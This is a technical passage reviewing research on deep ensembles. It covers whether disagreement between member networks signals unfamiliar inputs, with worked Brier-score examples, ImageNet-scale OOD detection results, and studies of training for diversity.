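The study covered ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each made of copies of one architecture. Some of the shifted images came from CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which contain new photographs collected by the original procedures. Others came from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but uses shrunken ImageNet photographs. The rest were the original test images with added blur, fog, noise and similar corruptions.

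Variance was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones, as the common explanation predicts, but it was nearly the same in both sets among images with equal member uncertainty. To see how both can be true, suppose that in each set the variance averages 0.01 on images where the members are fairly sure and 0.10 where they are unsure. If the members are unsure about 10% of familiar images and 40% of shifted ones, the average variance is 0.019 on familiar images and 0.046 on shifted ones. The average more than doubles only because the members are unsure about a larger share of the shifted images.

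Abe and colleagues measured the remaining difference by fitting a curve of expected variance against member uncertainty for each set of images and comparing the areas under the curves. The areas differed by about 1% in their two main examples. They also shuffled the familiar and shifted images together 100 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce, and many of the observed differences were within that range. Mutual information gave similar results. The exceptions, such as one DenseNet ensemble on images with the strongest Gaussian noise, followed no consistent pattern across networks and datasets.

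An exact Gaussian process passes the same kind of test. Abe and colleagues fitted one to 25 points between 0 and 5, with noise that varied along the axis. Its posterior variance was much higher between −5 and 0, where there were no data, than at inputs in the training range with equal noise. They conclude that ensemble members should not be interpreted as true posterior samples.

The two comparisons hold slightly different things fixed, though. The Gaussian process used a known noise function, which lack of data cannot affect. A classifier has no separate output for noise, so its members' probabilities can also spread out because an image is unfamiliar. Comparing images with equal member uncertainty removes this effect of unfamiliarity along with the noise. The result therefore shows that variance is largely redundant once the members' own uncertainty is known, not that it is unrelated to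 unfamiliarity.

Other work also finds that aleatoric and epistemic estimates move together. In the wildfire forecasting models of *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), their rank correlation was as high as 0.91. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) gives more support to the role of disagreement. It separates uncertainty due to the choice of training data from uncertainty due to random training, and finds that random training appears to account for most of the total. It gives this as the reason ensembles work well despite capturing only the random-training part. This does not settle whether disagreement adds anything to the members' own uncertainty.

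### Variance as the gain from averaging

The variance has another exact meaning. The Brier score of a prediction is the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. Lower scores are better. For every input,

average member score − ensemble score = variance between members

The score is a convex function of the prediction, so averaging can never make it worse than the members' average, and the left side cannot be negative. (The equation in the main text of the paper has the two scores the wrong way round, but the derivation in its appendix has the correct sign.)

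If the first class is true, the members (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) from the earlier example score 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, which average 0.26. The ensemble predicts (0.7, 0.3) and scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The gain is 0.26 − 0.18 = 0.08, which equals the variance. If the second class is true, the members' average score worsens to 1.06 and the ensemble's to 0.98, but the gain is still 0.08.

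The log loss behaves differently. In the same example, averaging improves it by 0.04 if the first class is true and by 0.29 if the second is. The gain is still zero if all members agree, which is why the graph networks of Vieira and colleagues improved so little when combined.

Disagreement therefore improves an ensemble's predictions compared with those of its average member. This holds on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so it does not explain a special advantage on unfamiliar ones. It also does not show whether another improvement to the network would achieve the same result.

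### An ensemble against one larger network

Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single WideResNet-18-4, a wider network of similar design. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on the shifted images of CIFAR-10.1. For each image, they then calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

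These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because both improvements are measured from the same ResNet-18. When that network gets an image badly wrong, both alternatives have room to improve on it. Even if the three scores were independent and equally variable, the two improvements would have a correlation of 0.5. The controls are more informative. Abe and colleagues repeated the comparison with pairs of ensembles and pairs of single networks that performed about equally well, and they could not distinguish the resulting patterns of improvement from the pattern for an ensemble and a wider network.

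They interpret variance as an estimate of how much a larger network would improve the prediction. Dern and colleagues later proved this for random-feature models. On this view, disagreement provides no information that a single network could not.

The same study examined how well performance on familiar images predicts performance on shifted ones. Single networks that were more accurate on CIFAR-10 also tended to be more accurate on CINIC-10. Ensembles followed the same trend, including ensembles of different architectures. They did better on shifted images than their members did, but no better than expected from their accuracy on familiar images. The same was true for Brier scores and likelihoods. On one measure of calibration, ensembles had an advantage on CIFAR-10.1, but not on the other two shifted datasets. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the apparent advantage of ensembles narrows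 once their members are properly calibrated.

Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, because it is not always easy to train a single network that performs as well. Recent work on language models suggests that in some settings it may not be possible. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which studies training on a limited amount of text, an ensemble of three models reached a lower loss than the fitted trend predicts for even an infinitely large single model. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) finds that whether a single model or an ensemble is better depends on the budget and the maximum width allowed. With a cap on width, a wider single model is better at low budgets and an ensemble is better at high ones. When the cap is sixteen times higher, the widest single model beats ensembles of narrower models at large budgets,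 but ensembles of the widest models do better still.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* argues that ensembles become more competitive with single models as models grow. It divides an average member's avoidable loss into the part that averaging removes, which it calls the spread, and the part that remains in the ensemble. Both shrink with size, but the spread shrinks more slowly. For one model family, the fitted trends imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the spread by about 30% and the remaining part by about 45%. If both trends continue, an ensemble must eventually beat a single model with the same total number of parameters or the same training compute.

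At the sizes tested so far, most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger single model. The gap generally narrowed with size, and some ensembles had a lower loss on specialised data such as chess games and chemical formulas. The paper presents these results as an argument against the conclusion of Abe and colleagues. But they concern whether one larger model predicts as well as an ensemble for the same budget, not whether disagreement is a special signal of unfamiliarity.

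Another result in the paper is closer to that question. The researchers used a much larger reference model to estimate how much a smaller model was missing on each passage of text. Among the larger of the smaller models, disagreement predicted this better than entropy did, so in this setting it was useful beyond the members' own uncertainty. But it predicted the difference from a larger model, which is what Abe and colleagues say disagreement measures.

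The spread also depends on how separately the members train. The researchers trained models that shared the early part of their training and then continued separately, and found that the spread shrank as the shared part grew. Based on the fitted trend, sharing the first half of training would remove about 63% of the spread between fully independent models. Ensembles that save compute by fine-tuning one pretrained model with small adapters lost even more of the spread, so both designs give up much of any benefit that comes from disagreement.

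### New classes at ImageNet scale

Abe and colleagues tested shifted images of classes that the networks were trained on, while Xia and Bouganis tested images of new classes. Xia and Bouganis trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and used nine OOD datasets, ranging from similar ImageNet classes to plants and animals, medical images and noise. The table shows the average results and those for iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs. "Accepted" is the share of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of images from the training classes, so lower is better.

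| Score | AUROC, average | Accepted, average | AUROC, iNaturalist | Accepted, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 0.860 | 62.1% | 0.896 | 59.2% |
| Predictive entropy of the ensemble | 0.882 | 58.0% | 0.911 | 57.2% |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.881 | 57.5% | 0.917 | 52.3% |
| Mutual information | 0.835 | 78.8% | 0.820 | 90.1% |
| Energy of a single network | 0.886 | 47.7% | 0.908 | 46.2% |
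| Average Energy of the members | 0.902 | 43.4% | 0.924 | 40.1% |

Mutual information did worse than the entropy of a single network, although it takes five networks to compute. The average entropy of the members, which ignores their disagreement, did about as well as the ensemble's predictive entropy, and clearly better on iNaturalist.

Xia and Bouganis attribute the failure to the need for members to disagree confidently. On many OOD images, each member spreads its probability widely, which tends to keep mutual information low but does not force it to be. A member with an entropy of 3 spreads its probability over the equivalent of about 20 classes, so five such members could cover entirely different groups of the 200 classes and reach the maximum mutual information of log 5. In practice, the members seem to spread their probability over much the same classes.

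The researchers also repeated Abe and colleagues' comparison using entropy. For a given average entropy, mutual information was similar on familiar and OOD images, though slightly higher on a dataset of textures. It also varied much less than average entropy, so it had little influence on their sum.

Xia and Bouganis propose that an ensemble beats a single network because each member is a detector that makes its own mistakes, and averaging the detectors' scores cancels some of them. Suppose two members give a familiar image entropies of 0.2 and 0.8, and an OOD image entropies of 0.9 and 0.5. Only the first member ranks the images correctly, but the averages, 0.5 for the familiar image and 0.7 for the OOD image, are in the correct order. For this to work, the members have to make different mistakes about which images are unfamiliar, but they don't have to predict different classes for the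 unfamiliar image.

If this explanation is right, averaging should also improve other scores. Xia and Bouganis tried Energy, the negative logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, which is low when the logits are large. Averaging Energy over the members gave the best results in the study. But the choice of score mattered at least as much as using an ensemble. One network with Energy accepted 47.7% of OOD images on average, while five networks with predictive entropy accepted 58.0%.

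Mutual information was the best score on one dataset, ImageNet-O. Its makers selected images of new classes that a trained ResNet classified with high confidence. Xia and Bouganis suggest that ensemble members are individually more confident on such images, which leaves room for their predictions to differ.

Disagreement has also done well on other kinds of data. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) trained five networks on hospital records of intensive-care patients and tested whether they could recognise records of newborns as unfamiliar. Disagreement, measured by mutual information, reached an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.701 for the highest class probability, but this was a single ensemble with no repeated runs. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) also found mutual information more informative than entropy when networks trained on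 CIFAR-100 had to detect CIFAR-10 images. In the earlier tests by D'Angelo and Fortuin, disagreement was the better score for clothing and predictive entropy for CIFAR-10. The result at ImageNet scale is therefore strong evidence that disagreement is not a better score in general, but it does not rule out using disagreement in some settings.

In image segmentation, where networks label every pixel, *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) found that ensembles were best at detecting OOD images. Their disagreement also collapsed less than that of methods that draw all members from one training run. These results fit both the common explanation and the alternative, since separately trained networks probably also make more varied detection mistakes.

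### When training for disagreement does harm

If disagreement caused the advantage, training members to disagree more should help. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on 574 classification ensembles, nearly all of four members. They trained the members together and used four ways to measure disagreement on the training images:

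- the variance of the probabilities that members give to the true class, divided by the largest of them
- the average divergence between each member's prediction and the mean prediction of the others
- mutual information
- the Jensen gap, which is the average loss of the members minus the loss of the ensemble.

With the Jensen gap, for example, the training objective was

$$\text{ensemble loss} + (1+\gamma)\cdot\text{Jensen gap}$$

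At γ = 0, this equals the members' average loss, as in ordinary training. A negative γ encourages disagreement by penalizing it less, and a positive γ discourages it.

The effect depended on network size. Encouraging disagreement improved accuracy in 73% of 86 experiments with small networks (ResNet-8 and LeNet). With large networks, such as ResNet-18 and DenseNet, it reduced accuracy in 61% of 134 experiments and made no significant difference in another 29%. Discouraging disagreement harmed 56% of the ensembles of small networks, but 74% of the ensembles of large networks did at least as well as before. On ImageNet, with three ResNet-18 networks and the Jensen gap, accuracy fell from 71.5% with ordinary training to 71.1% at γ = −0.5 and 70.2% at γ = −0.9.

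The proposed explanation is that large networks classify most images correctly and with high confidence. If all members are confident in the correct class, they can only disagree if at least one of them gets worse. Suppose two members both give the true class a probability of 0.99, and training for disagreement lowers one of them to 0.5. With two classes, the variance of their predictions rises from 0 to 0.12, but their average Brier score worsens from 0.0002 to 0.25. The ensemble's Brier score is the average minus the variance, so it worsens from 0.0002 to 0.13. Small networks make more mistakes and fewer confident predictions, so they can benefit more from disagreement.

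Training cannot limit disagreement to the new images that the ensemble will get wrong, because those images can't be identified in advance. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the test images with the greatest disagreement. The explanation also implies that the harm should disappear in regression, where one member can predict too much and another too little, so their errors cancel. Large regression networks did benefit from encouraging disagreement. It also did less harm to classifiers trained with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence.

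Combining different architectures can also create disagreement without making any member worse. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,000 such ensembles from existing networks. These did slightly better than single-architecture ensembles whose members were equally good. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which made very similar predictions. Among random forests, by contrast, the best was also the most diverse.

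Later studies report similar failures. *VICAL* (2026) found that, on image collections in which some classes are much rarer than others, pushing members away from the ensemble's average prediction increased their diversity but reduced accuracy, and pulling them towards it helped. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), ensembles trained with negative correlation learning, a classic diversity penalty, had about the same loss on OOD data as ordinary ensembles. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* found that a penalty increased the spread at every model size, but the members' higher losses largely cancelled the gain.

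These results mainly concern the quality of predictions, not the detection of new classes. The 2023 study included shifted images from CIFAR-10.1, but it measured accuracy, likelihood and calibration. A method could lower accuracy and still improve detection. The study also left out methods that push apart weights, features or gradients, and it rewarded disagreement on the training images. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work reports gains when additional data are available.

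### Far from the data, disagreement is the only signal left

The close relation between variance and member uncertainty cannot hold at every distance from the training data. No experiment in these studies tests this, but it follows from the theorem of Hein and colleagues that a ReLU classifier becomes certain of one class along almost every ray. Far enough out, every member of an ensemble is certain, so the average member uncertainty is zero. If a share $v_k$ of the members settles on class k, the variance between them is

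$$1 - \sum_k v_k^2$$

For an ensemble of five, this gives:

| Input | Average member uncertainty | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, all members certain of the correct class | 0 | 0 |
| Far away, votes split 3–2 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Far away, all votes for one class | 0 | 0 |

The first two inputs have equal member uncertainty but very different variances. The relation that Abe and colleagues found could hold here only if confident members contradicted one another just as often on familiar images, and accurate classifiers rarely do that. *JUCAL* describes the extreme case, in which equal numbers of members are certain of different classes, and recommends treating it as high epistemic uncertainty.

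The scores that did best at ImageNet scale can fail at this distance. The average entropy of the members goes to zero, which ranks the input among the most familiar. Average Energy also fails if at least one logit of every member rises along the ray, because the Energy then falls without limit and the input eventually scores as more familiar than any training image. Only disagreement can still identify the input as unfamiliar, and only when the members predict different classes.

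ImageNet-O suggests that disagreement can be useful even on photographs, which are not infinitely far from the training data. Its usefulness depends on how confident the members are on the unfamiliar input. Disagreement adds little when they are unsure, because their own uncertainty already identifies the input, but it may help when they are confident and their own uncertainty is useless. Predictive entropy includes both the members' own uncertainty and their disagreement, so it keeps any signal that disagreement provides. In the tests of Xia and Bouganis, including disagreement made almost no difference to the average AUROC, which was 0.882 for predictive entropy and 0.881 for the members' average entropy.
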